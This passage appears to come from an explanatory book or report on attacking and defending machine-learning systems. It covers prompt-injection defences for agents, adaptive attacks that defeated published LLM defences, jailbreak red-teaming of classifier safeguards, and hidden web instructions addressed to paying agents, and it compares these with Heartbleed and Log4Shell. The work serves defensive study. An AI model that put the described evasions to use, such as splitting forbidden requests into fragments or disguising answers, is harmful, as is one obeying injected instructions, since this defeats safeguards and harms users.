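CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, takes this further. A privileged model writes a short program from the user's request alone, so the commands are fixed before the data arrive, as in a parameterised query. Ordinary software runs the program and calls a second, quarantined model whenever untrusted text needs interpreting. The quarantined model has no tools, and the privileged model never receives the untrusted text.

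CaMeL reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) tested it on AgentDojo, a simulated office with email, banking, travel booking and team chat. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that AgentDojo scores an attack by checking what changed, for example whether money left an account. Hu and colleagues also tested agents that repair software from bug reports, which strangers can write. Both sets of attacks in the table were fixed in advance.

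| Design | Test | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | AgentDojo | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| CaMeL | AgentDojo | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| Twin Agent | AgentDojo | 62.9% | 0.1% |
| No defence | Software repair | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Complete isolation | Software repair | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Twin Agent | Software repair | 62.5% | 0.0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only half as many tasks. To save computation, Hu and colleagues allowed it 3 retries instead of the usual 10. They estimated that it would score about 35% with all 10, which is still a large loss. The AgentDojo tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from 2025, and a stronger model might write better plans. Software repair has a more basic problem, because under complete isolation the agent that can change the code gets no information about the bug report and therefore can't determine what to repair.

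Twin Agent, Hu and colleagues' own design, lets a little text through. One agent reads everything but can't act, and it passes short hints to a second agent, which can act but sees only those hints. A detector checks the hints first, and in the software tests they were limited to 100 characters. The design relies on the observation that successful attacks on recent models tend to be long. It roughly doubles the cost of running the agent and offers no guarantee. When the researchers designed attacks specifically against it, 11 of 232 (4.7%) succeeded. None of the 11 worked again in five reruns each, so luck played a large part, but an attacker who can file many bug reports may need to succeed only once.

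Other designs restrict the kind of information that passes between the two models. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) allows only a few data types, such as whole numbers, and excludes free text. An attacker can still cause a number to be wrong but can't put an instruction in it. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) tested a weaker version that passes on a summary in a fixed format. No attack succeeded, but 63.7% of the injections left some trace in the summaries, so this defence depends on the second model continuing to ignore those traces.

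Developers can also ask the user to approve each sensitive action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded users may approve unsafe ones.

### How much harm good design prevents

These limits work well against theft and sabotage, where the attacker needs the system to send, pay or delete something the user didn't ask for. They do much less against an attacker who only wants the system to give a false answer.

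The NCSC's CV is an example of the second kind. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues would have a separate, isolated model score each CV, so that hidden text in one couldn't lower a rival's score, though it could still raise the candidate's own. They reply that a very good-looking CV would do the same. This is only partly reassuring, since adding hidden text takes little effort and no qualifications. A recruiter who reads the top-ranked CVs would probably notice that the score didn't match the candidate's qualifications, but an employer who invites candidates automatically would not.

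*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that an agent can take a false account number from an invoice and pay the wrong person even if it never follows outside instructions. Hand-written payment software would make the same mistake, so separating instructions from data would not prevent this kind of fraud.

Attackers have begun to hide instructions for language models in web pages. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that Google searched archived web pages for such instructions and found 32% more malicious ones in February 2026 than in November 2025. Many of the other hidden instructions were harmless, such as requests to write like a bird, and neither Google nor the security firm Forcepoint found a sophisticated campaign. Forcepoint did find a page with complete instructions for a PayPal payment, addressed to agents that can spend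 money. An assistant that can only summarise pages could not have carried them out.

David C recommends giving a model no more privileges than the person whose text it reads. The rule came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. It barely limits an assistant that summarises web pages, but it is much harder to apply to a software agent that has to read a stranger's bug report and then change the code.

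## How far defences have raised the cost of attack

Limiting a model's privileges reduces the damage from an attack, but the model stays as easy to fool. Many researchers have tried to make models harder to fool, but most of the defences that others later examined closely were much weaker than their inventors had claimed. A few have held up, and companies now spend enough on chatbot safeguards that testers need measurably more hours to break them.

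### Why a single flaw is hard to patch

As with the learned spam filter, an image classifier's mistake cannot be traced to a single faulty line that a programmer could correct. Developers also have no description of correct behaviour to check a repair against, because they never wrote down which arrangements of pixels count as a cat. They only supplied examples, which leave the right answer unspecified for almost every other image.

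The developer can still add the misclassified image to the training data with its correct label and train the model further. That may fix that one image, but the attacker needs only one other altered version that the model gets wrong. If each of the 150,528 values in a 224×224 colour image may change by at most 8/255, each can take up to 17 levels, so a single image has about 10¹⁸⁵⁰⁰⁰ altered versions.

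Training against one method of attack can fail in the same way. Mądry and colleagues trained networks on images altered by the single-step attack, with large alterations allowed. The networks learned to handle the narrow set of alterations that this attack produces, but had no resistance to projected gradient descent and did poorly on ordinary images. Retraining changes weights that the model uses for all its other answers, so any correction can cause new mistakes, and the developer will find only those that the tests cover.

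### Checking every possible input

Developers can at least specify part of what they want, for instance that no change within the budget should alter the label. A program could then try to prove that a network meets this requirement, but *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed why such proofs are difficult.

Their networks consist of units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. If we knew which of these each unit would do, the network would reduce to linear equations, and a standard solver could quickly check whether any permitted input breaks the requirement. But n units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. For 300 units that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many to try. Katz and colleagues prove that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, like the problem of fooling tree ensembles described earlier, so nobody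 knows a method that is fast in every case.

Particular cases can be much easier. Reluplex, a program by Katz and colleagues, works out what each unit does only when necessary, and it can often ignore most units. They used it on 45 networks of 300 units each, whereas earlier specialised tools had managed only 10 to 20 hidden units. The networks were prototypes for a system that keeps drones from colliding with other aircraft. Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that the networks they checked would never report a clear path when another aircraft was close and on a collision course.

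Two years later, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reported that no exact method had handled networks of more than about 100,000 units, and that networks of that size had to be trained in a way that limited what they could learn. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) has since extended the approach to convolutional networks.

Engineers could also state the requirement for the aircraft networks in terms of the networks' inputs, such as speed and course. More computing power can't make this possible for photographs, because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixel values. A proof there can cover only the partial requirement that small changes to the image don't change the label.

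### Defences that hid the gradient

When a defence has no proof of robustness, researchers judge it by attacking it. A fair test needs an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. All nine were claimed to have white-box robustness, but none had a proof.

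Seven of them worked by making the gradient unusable. Some added a processing step that has no gradient. Others altered the image at random before classifying it, so the gradient came out differently each time. A third group passed the image through so many rounds of calculation that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or grew out of control. In each case, projected gradient descent failed because it had no useful gradient to follow, but the images that fooled the model still existed.

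Athalye and colleagues found ways to recover useful gradients. They replaced the step that had no usable gradient with a smooth approximation, but only when computing the gradient, and they averaged over many random alterations. For the long calculations, they reformulated the search to avoid them. They defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly. Under attack, the four defences that protected CIFAR-10 classifiers against changes of about 8/255 left them with between 0% and 9% accuracy.

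Researchers responded by testing their defences more carefully. Hardly any had used adaptive attacks in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. That year, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen newer defences from major conferences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* and got past all of them. Under attack, most of the protected models did no better than unprotected ones. One defence still relied on hiding the gradient, two years after Athalye and colleagues' results. It set all but the largest outputs of each layer to zero, which made the network's predictions jump at the slightest change and left its gradient useless.

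Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those the defences' inventors had tried. Many inventors had reused an adaptive attack written for an earlier defence without changing it to suit their own. Others had set the search to maximise a quantity that didn't correspond to a wrong answer, so even a perfect search could have failed. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the tests had not shown the defences to work, but not that the ideas behind them are worthless.

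### Twelve defences for language models

The same thing happened with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Marking untrusted text or repeating the user's request | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
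| Adding an optimised safety instruction | RPO | 96–98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96–100% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Comparing the model's actions with those in a second, hidden run | MELON | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

The twelfth defence, Data Sentinel, gives the model a secret test to check whether the input has hijacked it. Nasr and colleagues evaded it in every case and made the model do a task other than the one assigned, with over 80% accuracy.

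Protection fell most for defences that had looked almost perfect against fixed attacks. MetaSecAlign let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks but 96% of adaptive ones. Spotlighting had earlier done well against a single fixed attack. In AgentDojo it let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks, but the adaptive search got past it more than 95% of the time.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of tests, the participants collectively succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. With images, a short program usually beats any human attacker. Gradient-based attacks on text are still unreliable, so a strong attack on a language model often takes a skilled person's time.

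These results don't measure how much time or money an attack takes. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and say they were testing whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. Their search also used the detectors' confidence scores, which a commercial service could keep secret. The tests differed between defences, so the table can't be used to rank them. A detector that a determined expert can beat may still stop careless attackers, and Nasr and colleagues recommend detectors for that purpose.

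### How the original tests went wrong

Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none does. Reported robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under every attack tried. It is an upper limit, because a better attack can only lower it.

Athalye and colleagues listed warning signs of a hidden gradient. For example, a single large step may work better than many small ones, random guessing may find errors that the gradient search missed, or the attack may fail even with no limit on how much it can change the image. Researchers then began to treat defences that showed none of the signs as sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that the list does not cover every case, so passing it is only weak evidence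 that a defence is sound.

The usual mistake in testing defences for language models is to use a fixed collection of old attacks. A defence may have learned from very similar examples, and an attacker can write something different. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public collections were often among the easiest to break. Automatic grading can also be wrong, because the grader is usually a model too and attacks can fool it. Nasr and colleagues checked their own successful attacks by hand.

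### Adversarial training

Adversarial training, the one defence that Athalye and colleagues singled out as living up to its inventors' claims, builds the attack into training. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues instead looked for weights that make the *worst* loss within the budget small:

min over w of (1/n) · Σ max over δᵢ of ℓ(f(xᵢ + δᵢ; w), yᵢ), where no value in δᵢ exceeds ε

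For each training image xᵢ, projected gradient descent searches for the change δᵢ that most increases the model's loss. The training program then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on that altered image, and repeats the search as the model changes. Because each search produces new attacks, the model can't just memorise a fixed set.

The search slows training. Mądry and colleagues used seven attack steps per image on CIFAR-10, and each takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training takes roughly eight times as long. Robust models also need to be larger. Small networks trained this way gave every image the same label, although ordinary training worked on them. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, notes that using a larger model further increases the computation needed relative to ordinary training.

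On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255, the adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design after ordinary training. Its accuracy fell to 45.8% under a 20-step attack. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% in their own tests.

Defences have improved slowly since then. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests models with AutoAttack, the set of attacks used on the deepfake detectors. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, invites outsiders to submit stronger adaptive attacks. The table compares Mądry and colleagues' network with the leaders as of April 2026. CIFAR-100 is a similar collection with 100 classes instead of ten.

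| Model | Dataset | Unaltered images | Under the strongest known attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | CIFAR-10 | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| RobustBench leader | CIFAR-10 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| RobustBench leader | CIFAR-100 | 75.22% | 42.66% |

The leading CIFAR-10 model halved the failure rate under attack and recovered most of the lost ordinary accuracy. Its developers added 300 million synthetic training images to the dataset's 50,000 real ones, which fits the theory that robust models need far more data. Such scores remain provisional. The second-place model had a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but an attack adapted to it lowered that to 73.10%.

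A robust accuracy of 73.71% gives more protection when the attacker has to alter one particular picture, because the attack will then fail nearly three times in four. If any of ten random pictures will do, there is about a 95% chance that the model gets at least one wrong. The figure also applies only to the stated budget. In the tests described earlier, adversarially trained models did very badly against much larger changes, and an attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign does not keep to a pixel budget at all.

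*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists poor scaling to large models among the method's other weaknesses. It concludes that no existing defence is at once scalable, provably secure and robust against the range of attacks that matter for deployed systems that handle both images and text.

### Guarantees from random noise

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for large networks without checking every unit. The classifier makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and returns the label that the network gives most often. The noise comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Suppose the network gives the most common label to a share pA of all possible noisy copies and the runner-up to a share pB. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter prove that no change to the image shorter than

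R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

in Euclidean distance can alter the answer. As in the formula for the spheres, Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

For example, if σ = 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, with pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the two converted values are 2.33 and −2.33, so R = 0.125 × 4.65, or about 0.58.

The guarantee works because the noise is much larger than the attack. Changing the image by a distance of 0.5 moves the centre of the noise by two standard deviations, but the old and new clouds of noisy copies still overlap. Even if the network made the worst possible errors where they don't overlap, the leading label would keep Φ(2.33 − 2), or about 63%, of the copies. At a distance of 0.58 that share could fall to 50%, so the guarantee ends there. The argument doesn't depend on the network's design or on which attacks anyone has invented.

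Cohen and colleagues applied this to a ResNet-50 trained on noisy ImageNet photographs. The table gives the share of test images that the system classified correctly with a guarantee at each distance, using the best noise level for that distance.

| Guaranteed distance | Correct on unaltered images | Correct and guaranteed | Noise level σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
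| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

These distances are small. Spread evenly over a 224×224 colour image, a change of length 0.58 alters each value by about 0.4/255, a twentieth of the usual budget of 8/255. Developers can guarantee larger distances by adding more noise, but the network then classifies images less accurately.

A guarantee also takes a lot of computation. Nobody can calculate pA exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. This took 110 seconds per image on a graphics card and left at most a 0.1% chance of a false guarantee. Even if all 100,000 copies received the same label, the guarantee could cover a distance of only about 4σ. A prediction without a guarantee took 100 copies and 0.15 seconds. With so few copies, the program declines to answer when the vote is close. An attacker could exploit this by pushing images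 towards a tie, which would matter for a system that always has to give an answer.

### Safeguards around commercial chatbots

Nobody has defined a distance that separates harmless requests to a chatbot from harmful ones, so companies can't use this kind of guarantee. Some put separate classifiers around the model instead. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system from Anthropic in which one classifier checks the user's prompt and another checks the reply while the model is writing it. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

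This makes the classifiers easier to correct than the model itself. When a new threat appears, developers can revise the list, generate new examples and retrain only the classifiers. They still can't be sure the classifiers apply the list correctly to every input.

The first version added 23% to the computation needed to run the model and refused 0.38% of real users' queries. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes its successors. Testers had found two weaknesses in the older design. They could scatter fragments of a forbidden request through harmless material, or have the model disguise its answer so that the output classifier, which checked the answer without the prompt, did not flag it.

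An attacker who uses these disguises to get past the classifier may also receive a worse answer. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally but only 32.3% and 49% under two such attacks. The gap between the two lower scores suggests that a better disguise could reduce accuracy less.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate checks with an "exchange" classifier that reads the reply together with the prompt. This worked better but took 50% more computation, so they next had a smaller classifier screen everything and pass on only suspicious exchanges. In the final version, a linear probe does the first screening. It computes a weighted sum of numbers the chatbot has already produced internally, so it needs almost no extra computation. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, and the system combines the two scores.

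Paid testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk flaw if it drew answers to more than five of them, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Computation, relative to the older design | High-risk flaws found | Queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
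| Older design, rebuilt for comparison | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage screening | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final version clearly saves computation. It would add about 0.8% to the computation needed to run the model, assuming the older design still added 23%. It refuses one query in 2,000 (0.05%), so few ordinary users would notice it. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the first version's 0.38%, but their rebuilt copy of the older design refused only 0.073%, so most of the reduction did not come from the new architecture.

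The gain in security is less certain. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found one high-risk flaw, which took 30 hours to find. None found a method that worked on all eight questions. At the older design's rate, though, 198,000 attempts would have produced only three or four high-risk flaws, so finding only one might partly be luck. The systems also guarded different models, and the questions and rewards changed between rounds. Experts outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks, methods that work across most requests in a field, for the two-stage system, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

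Cunningham and colleagues also tried their probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier testing, where only about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. This is weak evidence by Nasr and colleagues' standard, because nobody wrote those attacks to get past the probe. The live testing is stronger evidence, even though Anthropic was testing its own product.

### From minutes to hours

Independent tests also suggest that attacks now take longer. Specialists at the UK AI Security Institute try to break the safeguards of leading models. *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), a talk by the institute's Xander Davies, reports that the time needed to find a jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models over six months. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) puts the increase at roughly 40-fold.

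The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that the specialists still found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. The expert time needed to find them is rising, according to the report, but only for certain models and categories of request.

Seven hours is a large increase over ten minutes but still less than one working day for one expert. It would deter someone acting on impulse but not a well-funded group. A universal jailbreak can also be reused or published until the company blocks it, so the work of finding it is spread over many requests. The measurement leaves out some obstacles a real attacker faces, such as losing an account after repeated suspicious queries.

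The protection is also uneven. Davies reports that getting help with biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave out the separate classifiers, so only the safeguards trained into the weights remain.

More capable models are not reliably harder to jailbreak. Davies found that scores on capability tests accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks, and he attributes the gains in resistance to companies' work on safeguards. Companies have so far focused most of that work on a few dangerous subjects, and an attacker may still need only minutes to jailbreak a model on any other subject.

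## Is hand-written software harder to attack?

Whether seven hours of expert work is a lot for breaking a chatbot's safeguards depends on how much work it takes to break other software. The claim's last premise is that hand-written software lacked the weaknesses of machine-learning systems, or had them to a lesser degree. This premise is hard to defend for the shared code that most of the internet runs on.

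### Monoculture before machine learning

People worried about identical software long before they worried about identical models. Geer, in *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, thinks the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest was probably the first to use the word "monoculture" for software, at a workshop in 1997. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) brought the idea to a wider public, arguing that Microsoft's dominance made its products a security risk. CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reports that Geer lost his job at the security firm @Stake after co-writing *CyberInsecurity*.

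Critics replied that attackers target popular systems whether or not the copies are alike. A commentator quoted in Internet News' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* pointed out that Macintosh users regularly got viruses in the early 1990s, when Apple had a double-digit market share.

Popularity gives attackers a reason to write an exploit, but the number of machines it works on depends on how similar their software is. Suppose an exploit takes 200 hours to write. If it works on 100,000 identical machines, the attacker spends about seven seconds of work on each. If those machines were split evenly between ten unrelated programs, the attacker would spend 72 seconds on each, which is still very little. A handful of alternatives therefore does little to deter attackers, and software would have to be much more diverse to add substantially to their work per machine.

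Microsoft took a step in that direction in March 2006, when it announced that Windows Vista would scramble its code. This technique generally loads parts of a program at memory addresses that vary from one machine to another. With 256 possible positions, an exploit that relies on one fixed address works on about one machine in 256 and usually crashes the program on the others.

This takes little effort because the program still does the same thing. Rearranging a model's weights so that it computes the same function would give no protection, since an adversarial example depends only on the function. Developers would have to train a different model, but the deepfake detectors described earlier could share weaknesses even when trained separately.

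### Heartbleed and Log4Shell

The encryption library OpenSSL contained a serious flaw for two years from March 2012. One of its features, Heartbeat, lets either end of a connection check that the other is still there. One side sends a short message and states its length, and the other side sends the message back. OpenSSL didn't check that the stated length was correct, so an attacker could send a few bytes, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever lay next to the message in the server's memory, which could include passwords and private keys.

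Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, estimate that 24–55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were initially vulnerable. The range is wide because many owners had patched their sites before the researchers began scanning. The upper figure comes from multiplying the share of encrypted sites that supported Heartbeat (60%) by the share of those that ran server software known to be affected (91%). At least 44 of the 100 most popular websites were vulnerable.

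The first exploit attempts came less than a day after OpenSSL announced the flaw in April 2014. The repair was one extra check on the length, and the 500 most popular sites had all installed it within 48 hours. But 11% of encrypted sites in the top million were still vulnerable after two days, and 3% after almost two months. Owners also had to replace any key that an attacker might have copied. Of the sites still vulnerable after two days, only 10% replaced their certificates within the next month, and 14% of those kept the old private key, so about 9% replaced both the certificate and the key.

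Log4j is a Java library that records what a program does. The records often contain text from outsiders, such as a name typed into a login form. In 2013 the Log4j team accepted a feature that made the library look up certain references in the text it recorded. In December 2021 the public learned that attackers could use such references to run their own code on a server, a flaw known as Log4Shell. Log4j was treating outsiders' text as instructions, as a language model does under prompt injection. But Log4j's developers could disable the feature and still have a working logging library.

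According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the flaw affected virtually every organisation with a network. One US federal department spent 33,000 hours on its response, or about 16 years of work for one person. Nobody had a list of the programs that contained Log4j, and the board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer. The board also found that attackers had exploited the flaw less than many experts had predicted, although no authoritative source tracks such attacks.

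Google (2021) counted 35,863 Java packages that depended on the affected code, over 8% of those in Maven Central, the main public collection. This count was too high, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that Google later recalculated it because it had included packages that used a companion component, log4j-api.

Neither case involved a trained model, but in both, attackers could reuse an attack more widely than they could most of the transfer attacks described earlier. A deepfake altered to fool one detector fooled a different detector 7% to 20% of the time on average. The Heartbleed message worked on any server that ran the flawed version with the feature turned on.

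The two cases also complicate the premise that flaws in models are harder to remove. Programmers can remove a coding error completely, but every user then has to install the new version. *AI makes finding open source flaws easier* (Kumari, 2026) reports an estimate by IBM and Red Hat for a hypothetical flaw in a common Java tool. Some 285,000 applications might need repair, which would take 5.7 million hours and cost $712.5 million, or 20 hours and $2,500 per application. A company that runs its own model can replace it for all users at once, but the new model will probably still have adversarial examples.

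### Code that only one firm uses

An attacker who spends 200 hours on one firm's in-house program gets only one victim. The attacker usually can't read the source code either, and so has to probe the program from outside. These obstacles are the best argument that in-house software is harder to attack.

A clean public record is weak evidence that a bespoke program has few flaws. Keeping the code secret shuts out people who would have reported a flaw, and in-house programs seldom appear in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, which mainly covers software with many users. Publishing code doesn't guarantee that anyone will check it, though. The faulty Heartbeat code was public for two years before somebody reported it.

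Repair times provide a little more evidence. Kumari cites one study in which serious flaws in applications and their interfaces took an average of 54.81 days to fix, and another in which flaws in third-party components had a half-life of 358 days. At a constant rate of repair, about a quarter of the third-party flaws would remain after two years. These figures suggest that firms fix their own code sooner than third-party code, but the average may leave out flaws that were never fixed, which a half-life includes, and the first study was not limited to in-house programs. Neither figure measures how many flaws in-house programs contain.

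Separately written programs also tend to have the same kinds of mistakes. SQL injection worked on many websites that shared no code, because their programmers had all pasted text typed by users into database commands. An attacker could try the same test on each site and adjust the details. Adversarial examples are similar, since one search procedure works on almost any classifier even when a particular altered image does not.

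### Filters written by hand

OpenSSL implements a published standard, so programmers can tell when it is wrong, but a spam filter or a malware detector has no such standard. An image classifier therefore differs from OpenSSL in its task as well as in how it was made, and it is fairer to compare the classifier with hand-written programs that did the same kind of job.

Those programs were easy to get past. A rule that blocks the word "lottery" misses "l0ttery". A simple antivirus signature is a stretch of bytes that appears in a known malicious file, and a version of the file without those bytes no longer matches. An attacker with a copy of the scanner could locate a single signature in a million-byte file in about 20 scans, by halving the section to be searched each time. HopSkipJump, by comparison, needed about 1,000 queries to alter a photograph convincingly. The attacker still has to change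 the bytes without breaking the program, and the antivirus company can add a signature for the new version.

Learned filters improved on this by adding up evidence from the whole message, so one misspelling rarely decides the result. But attackers could then offset the suspicious evidence by adding harmless content, like the extra keywords that got malicious PDFs past Biggio and colleagues' linear detector.

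Phishers, who build fake login pages to collect passwords, have used the same tricks against both hand-written and learned filters. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, note that phishers have blurred, cropped and stretched company names for decades to stop programs from reading them, and that this still works on learned detectors. Many products now combine hand-written rules with learned models. A network intrusion detector, for example, may first compare traffic with known signatures, so some inputs never reach a model.

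So for tasks that nobody can specify exactly, hand-written software does not appear harder to fool than machine learning, and the simplest rules seem easier to fool. Much of machine learning's apparent weakness comes from the tasks developers use it for.

### Following coverage instead of a gradient

A program made of exact rules has no gradient for an attacker to follow. The nearest equivalent is coverage-guided fuzzing. The fuzzer starts with a few valid files, changes them at random, and records which parts of the program run on each changed file. It keeps any file that reaches new code and changes it further. A crash may indicate a flaw.

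Coverage helps by rewarding partial progress. Suppose a program fails only on files that begin with four particular bytes. A random guess has a one in 256⁴ chance of matching them, or about one in 4.3 billion. If the program checks the bytes one after another, each correct byte leads to new code, so the fuzzer keeps that input and builds on it. It then needs around 256 guesses per byte, or about 1,000 in total, as long as it changes the right byte each time. If the program compares all four bytes in one operation, a partial match doesn't reach new code, and the fuzzer again needs billions of guesses. A gradient search has the same problem with a classifier whose scores are flat.

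*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker might fuzz a learned malware detector, trying random changes and keeping the best, instead of computing gradients. This resembles the Square Attack on images. Fuzzing takes more trials than a gradient search because the attacker can find out what a change does only by trying it.

Attackers also have more failures to find in an undefended image classifier, which has a failing input near almost every photograph. OpenSSL had 14 documented serious flaws in 13 years, according to Durumeric and colleagues. Six let an attacker run code and eight leaked information. There were surely others that nobody had found, but each flaw had to be discovered separately, and a programmer could then remove it. An adversarial image also needs no further work to serve as an attack, whereas most crashes need expert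 work to become exploits, and many never do.

### Language models that look for coding errors

Language models have recently made this search much cheaper. According to AI Central's *Examine Your Assumptions* (2026), a newsletter, the start-up depthfirst ran an AI agent over FFmpeg, a video library with 1.5 million lines of code, in June 2026 and reported 21 unknown flaws, some dating from 2003. The run cost about $1,000 in computing, or about $48 a flaw. According to the same newsletter, Anthropic's Mythos model had found a 16-year-old flaw in the library for roughly ten times the cost of depthfirst's whole run. Neither figure appears to include the staff time needed to check the results.

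In 2026 two security groups, with help from AI models, found flaws in PHP, the language behind around 70% of websites. Sundararajan's *Black October* explains that in 2004 someone had suggested such an attack was possible, but researchers couldn't make one work. Details of the flaws, called PHP2Shell, leaked before the PHP Foundation had a fix ready. The chief executive of Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, said the company saw attempted attacks rise from thousands to millions.

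Finding possible flaws is only the start of the work for software maintainers. Project Glasswing gives security researchers access to Anthropic's strongest models to look for such flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports an analysis of the project's public records by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck.

| Project Glasswing, 2 November 2026 | Number |
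|---|---|
| Flaws reported as found | 37,966 |
| Entered in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| Validated as real and not duplicates | 5,276 |
| Listed as fixed | 217 |

About 4% of the validated flaws had therefore been recorded as fixed after seven months. Anthropic says its capacity for manual checking is the bottleneck. It had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates by 8 October.

It claims that 94.2% of its findings are genuine, but Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, had a worse experience. He received 45 reports and had analysed 34 of them by early November. He judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities. One project can't establish the true rate. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a separate pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced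 thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

False alarms matter less to an attacker, who needs only one real flaw and can test candidates by trying to exploit them. Attackers can also start from other people's discoveries. Maintainers traditionally keep a flaw secret until a repair is ready, but InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can now turn small public clues into working exploits. The AI Central newsletter cites a Google report in which attacks using previously unknown flaws rose from an average of eight a month in 2025 to eleven in 2026. The increase may have other causes besides AI.

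Unlike developers of image classifiers, defenders of hand-written software can state exactly what many pieces of code should do, and sometimes prove that the code does it. Sundararajan reports that an Anthropic team used such proofs on more than 100 open-source libraries and found errors that trillions of test runs had missed. Making errors easier to find could therefore make shared code safer in the long run, provided that maintainers and users can keep up with the repairs, which they could not do in late 2026.

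### What attackers do in practice

Apruzzese and colleagues looked for signs that criminals use the attack methods described in research papers. In August 2022 they searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures, and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". These counts don't measure how common the attacks were, because keyword searches miss reports that use other terms and companies have little reason to publicise successful attacks.

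The researchers then examined a company's phishing detector, a set of image classifiers that looks for copied logos and login forms. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about 9,174 pages. They went through about 4,600 of these until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The table lists the methods used on these pages, some of which had more than one.

| Method | Pages out of 100 |
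|---|---|
| Changing the style of the company's name | 25 |
| Blurring the logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| Leaving out the company's name | 16 |
| Leaving out the logo | 13 |
| Using a different logo | 12 |
| Stretching the logo | 11 |
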